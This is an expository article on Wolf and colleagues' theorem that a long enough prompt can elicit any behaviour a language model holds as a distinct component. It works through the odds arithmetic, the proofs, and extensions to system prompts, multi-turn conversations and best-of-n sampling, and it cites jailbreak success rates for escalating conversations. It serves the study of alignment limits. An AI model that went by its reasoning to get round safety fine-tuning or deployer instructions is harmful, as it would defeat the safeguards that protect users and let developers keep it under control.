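# Whether a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour a language model has learned, and what this means for fine-tuning safeguards

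## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and it learns to produce insults, falsehoods and other undesired text as well as useful text. They then train it further to make the undesired replies rare. Users have still found inputs that bring such replies back, a practice known as jailbreaking. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) argues that jailbreaks point to a limit of this further training. According to the paper, if an undesired behaviour survives as a distinct part of the model, however improbable, then some input will make the model show it.

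The argument is about probabilities, and most of the vocabulary it needs comes from probability theory.

### Language models, tokens and prompts

In the technical sense, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. It assigns every finite text a number from zero to one, and all the numbers add up to one. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) both define it this way.

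No program could store a separate number for each of infinitely many texts, so a model works through a text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of characters, often a whole short word, which a fixed procedure (the tokenizer) turns into a number. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, "thanks" is the single token 27547. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and for the event that the text ends there. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

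$$p(y_1 \dots y_T) = p(\text{end} \mid y_1 \dots y_T)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

Many papers define a language model as a collection of next-token probabilities, without mentioning a distribution over whole texts. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) rightly treats this definition as only informal, since a model that is too unlikely to stop can put part of its probability on texts that never end. The argument about jailbreaks also needs the distribution over whole texts, because it compares how probable an entire input is under different sources of text.

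A prompt is the text that a model receives and then continues. Prompting a model conditions its distribution over texts, which means discarding every text that does not begin with the prompt and scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives a probability of 2 in 10,000 to texts that begin "Dear Sir" and 1 in 10,000 to texts that begin "Dear Sir, I regret". After the prompt "Dear Sir", the continuation ", I regret" has a probability of one half. Prompting does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. It only selects part of the existing distribution, and text that is very rare without the prompt can be common within that part.

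### In-context learning and fine-tuning

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a prompt containing a description of a task or some worked examples of it, and had the model continue with a new case. They call the resulting adaptation in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. A zero-shot prompt has only the instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Their few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 examples, because that was how many fitted in GPT-3's context window (the longest text a model can take in at once), which was 2,048 tokens.

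Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, describing in-context learning as a way of activating knowledge from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It also lists several rival interpretations, including Bayesian inference. In the Bayesian interpretation, the examples are evidence about what kind of text the prompt contains, and the model continues with more of that kind. Wolf and colleagues similarly treat the prompt as shifting weight between sources of text that the model already contains.

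Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with them the distribution itself. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes two forms that matter for safeguards. Fine-tuning by examples trains the model to predict each next token in texts it should imitate. Preference fine-tuning works on whole replies. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same question, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score replies, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. Automated judges can replace the people. Lambert stresses that preference training includes negative feedback, which marks some replies as ones to avoid. He also describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which developers use mainly to raise ability.

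*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the effect of RLHF as increasing the probability of preferred answers and decreasing the probability of the others. A fine-tuning safeguard is further training, of either form, meant to make undesired replies less likely. To elicit a behaviour is to make it likely by choosing the prompt, without changing the safeguarded model's weights.

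### Odds, log-odds and KL divergence

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For example, if the odds that a racehorse will win are 7 to 5, its probability of winning is 7/12 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes’ Theorem*, 2003).

Odds are convenient because you can update them on new evidence by multiplying. The same article gives the example of a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million died that year, so the odds against this person's death were about 114 to 1. Among the 16.6 million people aged 75 or over, 1.36 million died, so the odds against death in that group were about 11 to 1. Learning that the person was 75 or over therefore multiplies the odds of death by about ten. This factor, called the likelihood ratio, is the share of people aged 75 or over among those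 who died (57%) divided by their share among those who survived (5.6%).

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so evidence that multiplies the odds by some factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the log-odds. *odds technical explanation*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an example in which a probability rises from 1/3 to 4/5. The odds go from 1:2 to 4:1, a factor of eight. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the log-odds go from −1 to +2, so the evidence added 3 bits. This is about 2.1 in natural-log units, which the theorem uses.

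The log-odds scale compresses large differences between the probabilities of rare events. An event with a probability of one in a million has log-odds of about −13.8, and one with a probability of one in a trillion has log-odds of about −27.6. Training that makes a rare reply a million times rarer therefore lowers its log-odds by about 13.8, and a prompt must supply about 13.8 more units of evidence to undo the change.

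KL divergence measures how much evidence text from one source supplies, on average, that it did not come from another. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over text from $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose Anna ends nine sentences in ten of her letters with an exclamation mark and the rest with a full stop, while Ben uses each half the time. For a reader who doesn't know which of them wrote a letter, each exclamation mark raises the log-odds that it was Anna by ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, and each full stop lowers them by ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. If Anna is the writer, the average shift in her favour is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 per sentence. This is the KL divergence with Anna as $P$ and Ben as $Q$. With the roles exchanged it is 0.51, so the order matters. If the sentences are independent, ten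 from Anna shift the log-odds by 3.7 on average, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 40.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that the right prompt can get a model to produce anything may mean that the model gives every text some probability, that some prompt makes a given behaviour likely, or that such a prompt is short and somebody can find it. These claims differ greatly in strength, and people often treat support for a weaker one as support for a stronger one.

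That every text has some probability follows from softmax, the function with which models turn the scores $z$ of their tokens into probabilities. In the form that *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) gives, the probability of token $a$ is

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_b}}$$

Three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and −10 get probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.0005%. The last is tiny, but it is not zero, since the exponential function never reaches zero; *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) makes the same point about words. A product of positive numbers is positive, so every finite text has a positive probability, and it keeps one after every prompt. (Deployed systems often discard the least likely tokens before choosing among the rest, so even this much can fail in practice.)

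A positive probability does not show that a model has learned a behaviour. A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet it also gives every sequence a positive probability. Trained models even give positive probability to token sequences that no training text could contain. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer always turns "thanks" into one token, never into the three tokens "tha", "n" and "ks", but the model still gives the three-token version a positive probability. Vieira and colleagues regard this kind of probability as a plain mistake and propose methods to remove it.

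The fact that a model gives every text a positive probability doesn't imply anything about what prompts can do. For example, a model could draw each token from the same distribution, whatever came before. If every token has a positive probability in that distribution, so does every text, but no prompt changes the probability of any continuation.

The claim that some prompt makes a given behaviour likely is therefore separate and needs its own support. It means that, for a model with fixed weights, at least one prompt makes the behaviour dominate the model's replies. A behaviour here is broader than a particular string of words. Wolf and colleagues suppose that every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 on some scale, such as politeness, and they study the average score of the model's next sentence. Their argument relies on an assumption about the model's distribution of text rather than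 on chance. They assume that this distribution is a weighted sum of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved source, different enough for a prompt to favour one over the other.

A prompt can exist and still be useless to an attacker. It may be too long, because a proof that ranges over all finite texts allows prompts that no context window could hold. It may also be short but impossible to find by blind search, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens yields about 10<sup>94</sup> different prompts of 20 tokens. Wolf and colleagues give a formula for a prompt length that is sufficient under their assumptions. It is an upper bound on the length needed, and they note that shorter prompts may also work. Their result is weaker on how to find the prompt. The proof obtains it from the ill-behaved source, which they acknowledge nobody can access in real applications. They use an approximation of that source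 instead, and experiments are needed to show how well it works.

### Where the theorem comes from

The claim that such a prompt exists became a theorem in April 2023. A university web page, *A Theoretical Framework for Analyzing (Mis)-Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), announced the preprint on 21 April and listed Wolf, Wies and Shashua of the Hebrew University and Levine of the company AI21 Labs. The final version, which also lists Avnery of the Hebrew University, appeared under the preprint's title at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024 (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024).

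According to the abstract, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that the model has "a finite probability" of showing. "Finite" here means greater than zero. The abstract restricts the result to "the limits of this framework", and the theorem requires the behaviour to form a distinct component of the model. This is a much stronger condition than a positive probability, which softmax gives to every behaviour, learned or not.

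Where that condition holds, a safeguard that makes a behaviour a thousand or a million times less likely without removing it still leaves some prompt that elicits it. The safeguard only increases the prompt length that is guaranteed to be enough. Low rates of undesired replies in ordinary use would then be poor evidence of safety against a user who chooses prompts to get those replies.

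## Why a low starting probability can be overcome by a prompt

The weighted sum that Wolf and colleagues assume is what statisticians call a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is the ill-behaved source of text, $P_+$ is the well-behaved one, and the starting weight $\alpha$ is the share of $P_-$ before the model receives a prompt. The formula only requires that every text has the same probability as it would if one source were chosen at random, $P_-$ with probability $\alpha$ and $P_+$ otherwise, and the whole text came from that source. The program does not actually make this random choice.

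Wolf and colleagues motivate the split with the training data, which their conference slides describe as a mixture of sources such as GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia, each with its own distribution of text. You can sort any number of sources into two groups. The total weight of the ill-behaved group is $\alpha$, and the weighted average of its members is $P_-$. Since the model's average behaviour lies between the averages of the two groups, one group always behaves at least as badly as the model and the other at least as well. The theorem also assumes that, in trained models, the two groups differ enough and keep differing as the text gets longer, which the split alone does not guarantee.

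A prompt can raise the weight of $P_-$ because the lottery happens only once per text, which makes earlier sentences evidence about the source of later ones. If a new lottery chose the source of every sentence, the weight of $P_-$ would be $\alpha$ at every position, and no prompt could raise it.

### How a prompt changes the odds

Let $P(s)$ stand for the probability that a text begins with the prompt $s$. Of this probability, $\alpha P_-(s)$ comes from the ill-behaved source and $(1-\alpha)P_+(s)$ from the well-behaved one. The weight of $P_-$ after the prompt is its share of this probability:

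$$w(s) = \frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s)}$$

Dividing this by $1-w(s)$ gives the odds:

$$\frac{w(s)}{1-w(s)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The new odds are the starting odds times the likelihood ratio of the prompt, as in the example of the odds of dying among people over 75. The prompted model is still a mixture of the two sources, but the weights are now $w(s)$ and $1-w(s)$ instead of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$.

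A prompt changes the odds of $P_-$ against $P_+$ by the ratio of its probabilities under the two, however small both are. For example, a strange prompt may have a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup> under $P_-$ and 10<sup>−50</sup> under $P_+$. Neither source would ever produce it in practice, but it still multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by ten billion.

Suppose, for example, that every sentence is either good or bad and that each source produces its sentences independently. A sentence from $P_-$ is bad with probability 0.9, and a sentence from $P_+$ is bad with probability 0.01. Each bad sentence in the prompt then multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by 0.9/0.01 = 90. The table shows the effect of adding bad sentences for starting weights of one in a million and one in a trillion.

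| Bad sentences in the prompt | Weight of P₋ if α = 10⁻⁶ | Chance that the next sentence is bad | Weight of P₋ if α = 10⁻¹² | Chance that the next sentence is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1.0% | 10⁻¹² | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.008 | 1.7% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 39% | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.985 | 89% | 0.00007 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 90% | 0.006 | 1.5% |
| 6 | above 0.9999 | 90% | 0.35 | 32% |
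| 7 | above 0.9999 | 90% | 0.980 | 88% |

If $\alpha$ is one in a million, $P_-$ is about as likely as $P_+$ after three bad sentences and dominates after four. If $\alpha$ is one in a trillion, $P_-$ dominates after seven. Making the undesired source a million times rarer means the prompt needs three more bad sentences, because each one multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by about 90, and three of them multiply the odds by about 729,000, which is nearly a million.

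The switch is abrupt. Every bad sentence adds the same amount to the log-odds (ln 90, or about 4.5), but the weight hardly changes while the log-odds are far below zero, then rises from under 1% to over 98% within two sentences. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the switch happen later in the prompt, but no more gradually.

The ill-behaved component is also hard to detect without a prompt. The unprompted model produces bad sentences at a rate of 1.0% in both cases, and nearly all of them come from $P_+$. When $\alpha$ is one in a million, only about one in 11,000 of the bad sentences comes from $P_-$. Someone who sampled single sentences and counted the bad ones could hardly tell the two models apart, or tell either from a model with no ill-behaved component.

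Good sentences in a prompt have the opposite effect. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.99, or about one tenth, so it cancels roughly half the evidence from a bad sentence.

### The origin of the idea in work on in-context learning

Research on in-context learning had already treated the prompt as a way of selecting among sources. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumed that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, which governs how one token follows another. A model that has learned the distribution of such documents must infer the concept from the text so far to predict what comes next. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), this was the first interpretation of in-context learning as Bayesian inference.

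The running example is a prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt is improbable even as a biography, because real biographies go from a name to a nationality to an occupation and don't jump to another person. But the biography concept still gains weight as long as the prompt is more probable under it than under the other concepts.

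Xie and colleagues proved that this selection succeeds when each example provides more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away. The weight of every rival concept then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Their proof covers only the limit of infinitely many examples and text generated by hidden Markov models, a simple type of source.

They also trained small models on artificial text made from five concepts. The models' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When the training text had only one concept, extra examples did not help, and prompts built from concepts absent from the training text failed too. In this setting, at least, a prompt could only select among concepts the models had learned in training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. This fits the simple odds rule less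 well, because in the worked example above the order of the sentences makes no difference.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, modelled the training distribution as a mixture of tasks and proved that a finite number of examples of one task is enough to make that task dominate. The probability of the prompt under any rival task, relative to its probability under the right one, falls exponentially with the number of examples and with the KL divergence between the tasks. A sufficient number of examples therefore depends only logarithmically on the starting weight of the rarest task. The result holds even when the answers in the examples are replaced with random ones, so they conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it. They also mention evidence that real models can learn tasks absent from pre-training,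 which their analysis does not cover.

All three of these researchers also worked on the jailbreak theorem, which applies the same mechanism to a "task" that the developers have tried to suppress. A rare task that the prompt can still bring out is a success in the 2023 analysis but a failure of the safeguard in the later one.

Researchers dispute how closely real models follow Bayesian inference. *AutoElicit* (2024) mentions evidence that they violate the martingale property, a consistency condition that a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. This evidence is relevant to whether a trained model is a mixture of simple sources, but it doesn't affect the odds rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any distribution of the form $\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$, whatever computation produces it.

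### The definitions and the theorem

Wolf and colleagues state the general result using $B_P(s)$, the average behaviour score of the model's next sentence after the prompt $s$, on their scale from −1 to +1. If a bad sentence in the worked example scores −1 and a good one +1, the average is −0.8 for $P_-$ and +0.98 for $P_+$. The average for the whole model before any prompt is also +0.98.

A model is "γ-prompt-misalignable", for a negative number γ, if for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ some prompt $s$ brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The prompt can be any length and can differ between tolerances.

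Distinguishability is the requirement that text from $P_-$ keeps supplying evidence against $P_+$. The distribution $P_-$ is β-distinguishable from $P_+$ if, for every number of sentences $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_-,\;|s|=n}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_-(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,P_+(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big] > \beta$$

Given a text of $n$ sentences from $P_-$, each of the two sources has a probability distribution over the next sentence. The KL divergence between these distributions, averaged over such texts, must exceed β however large $n$ is. In the worked example the sentences are independent, so the divergence at every position is 0.9 × ln 90 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.82.

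The theorem applies to a behaviour if the model is a mixture with $\alpha$ above zero, $P_-$ is β-distinguishable from $P_+$, and the average score of $P_-$ is at most γ after every prompt. The last condition is demanding because it rules out an ill-behaved source that some prompts would make behave well.

Theorem 1 then says that the model is γ-prompt-misalignable, with a prompt of this many sentences (all logarithms are natural):

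$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The theorem covers a single prompt to a model without further protection. Wolf and colleagues extend it to system prompts, conversations and repeated sampling in other theorems. The theorem concerns only the model's next sentence, so for longer replies they suggest scoring whole paragraphs instead of sentences, which would change the values of α and β.

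### The proof

The proof has three steps, each of which is a lemma in the paper.

The opening step shows that some prompt is far likelier under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. Take a text $s$ of $k$ sentences from $P_-$. Since its probability is a product over its sentences, the log-ratio of the whole text is a sum with one term per sentence:

$$\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{P_-(s_i\mid s_1\dots s_{i-1})}{P_+(s_i\mid s_1\dots s_{i-1})}$$

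Averaged over texts from $P_-$, each term is the KL divergence in the definition of distinguishability, which exceeds β. The average of the sum therefore exceeds $k\beta$. Some text must do at least as well as the average, so a text exists for which $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ is below $e^{-k\beta}$. To push this ratio below any chosen number $\varepsilon'$, it is enough to take $k = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon'}$. (The paper's definition starts at $n = 1$, while this sum also uses the case $n = 0$, the opening sentence. Without that case the length grows by one sentence at most.)

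This step does not require the sentences to be independent, because each term already accounts for the earlier text. Wies and colleagues had to assume that successive passages from one source are nearly independent, an assumption that Wolf and colleagues relax.

The next step turns the likelihood ratio into a shift of weight. By the odds rule, the weight left to $P_+$ after the prompt is one divided by one plus the odds of $P_-$, and so

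$$1-w(s)\;\le\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$$

In Wolf and colleagues' version, the probability of every possible next sentence under the prompted model must come close to its probability under $P_-$. This follows from the inequality above, because the prompted model differs from $P_-$ only by the share that still belongs to $P_+$.

It remains to translate weight into behaviour. The average score of the prompted model differs from that of $P_-$ by $1-w(s)$ times the gap between the scores of the two sources. Scores lie between −1 and +1, so this gap is at most 2:

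$$\big|B_P(s)-B_{P_-}(s)\big|\;\le\;2\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$$

If a prompt's ratio is below $\varepsilon' = \alpha\varepsilon/4$, the model's average score is within ε of the score of $P_-$, which is at most γ by assumption. The model's average score is therefore below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, and the length $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon'}$ is the one in the theorem. Dividing by 2 instead of 4 would also be enough.

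The logarithm of $1/\alpha$ appears because the prompt has to raise the odds by a factor of about $1/\alpha$, and each sentence multiplies them by at least $e^{\beta}$ on average. If $\alpha$ is exactly zero, the logarithm is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

For the worked example with a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem guarantees an average score below −0.7. The formula gives about 4.6 sentences for a starting weight of one in a million and 8.2 for one in a trillion, which round up to five and nine. In the table, four and seven bad sentences are enough, with average scores of −0.77 and −0.76. The formula's numbers are higher mainly because it assumes 3.82 units of evidence per sentence, the average for text from $P_-$, whereas each sentence in a prompt of only bad sentences supplies 4.5.

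### How common such prompts are

Theorem 1 would be true even if only one text in a billion worked. Theorem 5, in an appendix, shows that most texts from $P_-$ work if they are long enough. It needs one more assumption, called σ-similarity, which keeps the evidence from varying too wildly: over $n$ sentences from $P_-$, the variance of the log-ratio must stay below $n\sigma^2$. A random text from $P_-$ then brings the average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$ with probability of at least $1-\delta$ if its length exceeds

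$$\max\left\{\frac{2}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right),\;\frac{4\sigma^2}{\beta^2\delta}\right\}$$

The proof compares the average with the spread. The average evidence in $n$ sentences grows in proportion to $n$, while its typical deviation grows only with the square root of $n$. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far below its average, the evidence is less than $n\beta - \sigma\sqrt{n/\delta}$ with probability of at most δ. Beyond $4\sigma^2/(\beta^2\delta)$ sentences, the deduction is smaller than half of $n\beta$. At least half of the expected evidence is then left, and twice the length of Theorem 1 makes up for the missing half. (One line of the printed proof has σ where the definition has σ². The formula above follows from the definition.)

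In the worked example, σ² is about 4.15. For a 90% chance of success, the formula gives 12 sentences (rounded up from 11.4) when $\alpha$ is one in a million and 17 (rounded up from 16.4) when it is one in a trillion. The formula again overestimates the length needed. Directly counting the possible combinations of good and bad sentences shows that a random seven-sentence text from $P_-$ succeeds 97% of the time when $\alpha$ is one in a million.

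Theorem 5 matters because it removes the need to search for a successful prompt. If such prompts were rare, an attacker might be unable to find one even though they exist. Under the theorem, an ordinary sample from the ill-behaved source is usually enough, though the attacker still needs access to that source.

### Evidence that weakens as the prompt grows

A fixed β is a strong requirement, because two sources might differ clearly in their opening sentences and then become harder to tell apart as each adapts to the preceding text. In another appendix, Wolf and colleagues therefore let the divergence shrink as the text grows, requiring only that it exceed $\beta/|s|^{\eta}$ after a text $s$, where $0 \le \eta < 1$. The evidence from $n$ sentences then grows like $\beta n^{1-\eta}$ instead of $\beta n$. This still rises without limit, so a long enough prompt exists.

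The sufficient prompt length increases to roughly $(L/\beta)^{1/(1-\eta)}$, where $L$ is the sum of the three logarithms in Theorem 1. When η is one half, the lengths in the worked example are squared, rising from 4.6 to about 21 sentences and from 8.2 to about 67. A millionfold reduction in α, which added fewer than four sentences under the original formula, now adds 46. The length still grows slowly with $1/\alpha$ (as the square of a logarithm), but a safeguard gains more from each reduction in α than it did before.

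At η = 1, which the appendix excludes, the guaranteed evidence grows only as the logarithm of the prompt's length. The sufficient length is then a power of $1/\alpha$, so an improbable behaviour could easily need a prompt too long for any context window. When η is above 1, the guaranteed evidence has a ceiling. If each sentence supplied $3.82/n^2$ units at position $n$, even an endless text from $P_-$ would supply only 6.3 units on average. That would multiply the odds by about 540, which is far too little to overcome a starting weight of one in a million. The argument therefore works only if the total evidence has no limit, though the evidence per sentence need not be constant.

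*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a later model of in-context learning with a similar form. It treats a model's log-odds for a concept as a starting term plus evidence from the examples in the prompt. The examples it uses are questions with two possible answers, one of which fits a given persona. The paper assumes that the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, to match the power laws that other researchers had observed in in-context learning. If real models behave this way, the relaxed condition describes them better than a fixed β does.

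### Why the formula does not show that fine-tuning makes every successful prompt longer

If fine-tuning lowers α and changes nothing else, the upper bound on prompt length in Theorem 1 rises, but the shortest successful prompt may not get any longer.

Wolf and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether a better aligned model needs a longer prompt to reverse its alignment. In their discussion, they say that it does and call this a "silver lining", because limiting prompt length might then serve as a safeguard in theory. Their caveat about shorter prompts, in the appendix on limitations, is more reliable. Proving that a longer prompt is necessary would require an upper limit on the evidence any single sentence can supply, and the theorem has no such condition.

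The shortest successful prompt can be shorter than the lengths from Theorem 1. Suppose that, in the worked example, one sentence has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under $P_-$ and of 10<sup>−19</sup> under $P_+$. Because it is so rare, it adds less than 0.004 to β, and the lengths from Theorem 1 remain 4.6 and 8.2 sentences. But using this sentence as the prompt multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by 10<sup>15</sup>. If α is one in a million, the odds become a billion to one in favour of $P_-$, and if α is one in a trillion, they become a thousand to one. A single sentence is enough in both cases, so reducing α a millionfold doesn't lengthen the shortest successful prompt. σ-similarity doesn't exclude such sentences, because it limits only the variance, to which a very rare sentence contributes little.

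In the original example, the three extra sentences were necessary because no sentence could supply more than ln 90. Real language has no such obvious limit. A phrase that is common in one part of the internet and almost absent elsewhere can be strong evidence about where a text comes from.

Fine-tuning may also change the two sources themselves, and therefore β. If training made the undesired behaviour a million times rarer but also raised β from 3.82 to 6.84, the two effects would cancel and the formula would still give 4.6 sentences. If β rose any further, the guaranteed prompt would be shorter after fine-tuning than before.

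## System prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Companies that run chatbots usually put a system prompt (text that steers the model) before the user's input. Conversations go on for many turns, and the model may answer the same prompt more than once. According to further theorems by Wolf and colleagues, a user can still bring out the undesired behaviour in these situations by writing more text.

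### System prompts

The system prompt changes the odds of $P_-$ before the user writes anything. In the earlier worked example, each bad sentence multiplies these odds by 90 and each good one divides them by about ten. Suppose α is one in a million and the system prompt is two good sentences. Four bad sentences from the user then bring the weight of $P_-$ to 0.40. Without the system prompt, three bad sentences bring it to 0.42, so the user needs about one more bad sentence to offset the deployer's two good ones.

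Theorem 2 adds one new quantity, β′, an upper limit on the average evidence that each sentence of well-behaved text gives for $P_+$ over $P_-$. As in Theorem 5, σ² limits how much the evidence varies per sentence and δ is the accepted risk of failure, here because the system prompt happens to supply unusually strong evidence. For a system prompt of $m$ sentences, a sufficient length for the user's prompt is

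$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)+\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,m+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}}+1$$

The first term is the length from Theorem 1. The second is the length needed to outweigh an average system prompt, and the third is a margin for an unusually strong one. The final 1 counts the bad sentence the user begins with, which is needed because the theorem assumes only that the sources are easy to tell apart after such a sentence. (The printed theorem has log 1/δ where its proof gives log 1/ε.) For long system prompts the second term dominates, so the length of the user's prompt grows roughly in proportion to that of the system prompt.

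In experiments with Meta's Llama 2, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 20, β′ at 30 and σ² at 50. If the starting weight α is about one in 500 million (log 1/α = 20) and δ and ε are both 0.1, the four terms for a two-sentence system prompt are 1.2, 3, 1.6 and 1, which add up to 6.8, or about seven sentences. Without a system prompt, the formula gives 1.2 sentences.

The bound is very loose. When Wolf and colleagues gave Llama 2 its default system prompt, the undesired behaviour appeared only about one sentence later than without it. The formula adds 5.6 sentences for a two-sentence system prompt and 3.6 for a single sentence, partly because it uses the highest value of evidence per sentence for the deployer's text and the lowest for the user's. The inputs are also rough. The theorem needs β′ and σ² for text from the well-behaved source, but Wolf and colleagues measured both on text from the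 ill-behaved one, and KL divergence depends on the direction.

Theorem 2 also treats the system prompt as a random sample from $P_+$, whereas in practice a deployer chooses the instructions and could look for wording that supplies far more evidence for $P_+$ than average. Under the theorem's other assumptions, the user would then need a longer prompt but could still succeed. Any fixed system prompt that $P_-$ could also have produced supplies finite evidence, while the user's evidence grows without limit.

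### Conversations

In a conversation, the model's later replies depend partly on its earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a user who starts by asking for a racist statement. An aligned model will probably refuse, and its refusal is then evidence for $P_+$.

Suppose the user in the worked example sends one bad sentence per turn and the model answers with one good sentence. Each round then multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by about 9 instead of 90. If α is one in a million, the weight of $P_-$ is 0.38 after the fifth bad sentence and 0.85 after the sixth, whereas three or four bad sentences were enough in a single prompt. If the model answers with two good sentences, each round multiplies the odds by 0.92. The odds then fall with every round, and the user never succeeds this way unless the model happens to give a bad reply.

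The user must therefore write enough in each turn to outweigh the reply. In Theorem 3, a conversation with $n$ replies of $m$ sentences each adds the following to the length from Theorem 1:

$$n\left(\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,m+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{nm}{\delta}}+1\right)$$

With the Llama 2 values and three replies of two sentences, the total is about 21 sentences, or seven per turn.

This does not mean that conversations are safer than single prompts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested several attacks on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On one set of harmful requests, long prompts full of harmful examples succeeded 10.1% of the time, while conversations that escalated gradually succeeded 100% of the time. The attacks differ in more than their format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of taking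 turns. But the result is consistent with a weakness in Theorem 3, which assumes that the model's replies are text from $P_+$. A reply that is already somewhat bad is evidence for $P_-$, so it helps the user elicit the bad behaviour.

### Choosing the best of several replies

A developer can have the model write $n$ replies, score them and show the user only the best. According to Theorem 4, this adds $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the sufficient prompt length. If $\beta$ is 20, choosing the best of 1,000 replies adds about a third of a sentence.

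The proof supposes that a bad reply gets through only if all $n$ replies come from $P_-$. If the prompt has raised the weight of $P_-$ to $w$, this happens with probability $w^n$, and at least one reply comes from $P_+$ with probability at most $n(1-w)$. The user therefore has to make $1-w$ about $n$ times smaller, and each additional sentence shrinks it by a factor of roughly $e^{\beta}$. In the worked example with α at one in a million, four bad sentences give $P_-$ a weight of 0.985. The chance that 100 replies all come from $P_-$ is then 22%, and a fifth bad sentence raises it to 98%.

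This proof has a gap because it treats the reply the user sees as an ordinary draw from $P_-$, although it is the best of $n$ draws. In the worked example, $P_-$ produces a good sentence one time in ten. Even if $P_-$ had all the weight, the probability that 100 replies would all be bad is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, which is less than 3 in 100,000. The user would nearly always see a good reply, and no prompt, however long, could bring the average score near −0.8.

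The theorem holds if every reply from the ill-behaved source $P_-$ scores γ or lower, but Theorem 1 only requires the average score to be that low. If $P_-$ sometimes produces well-behaved replies, choosing among replies protects much better than the formula suggests, provided the scoring is accurate.

### Asking again instead of writing a longer prompt

Repetition can also help the user, who may need only one bad reply. If each reply is bad with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one bad reply in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. An even chance of getting one takes about 693,000 attempts when $p$ is one in a million, and about 693 billion when $p$ is one in a trillion. The number of attempts grows in proportion to $1/p$, while the prompt length in Theorem 1 grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

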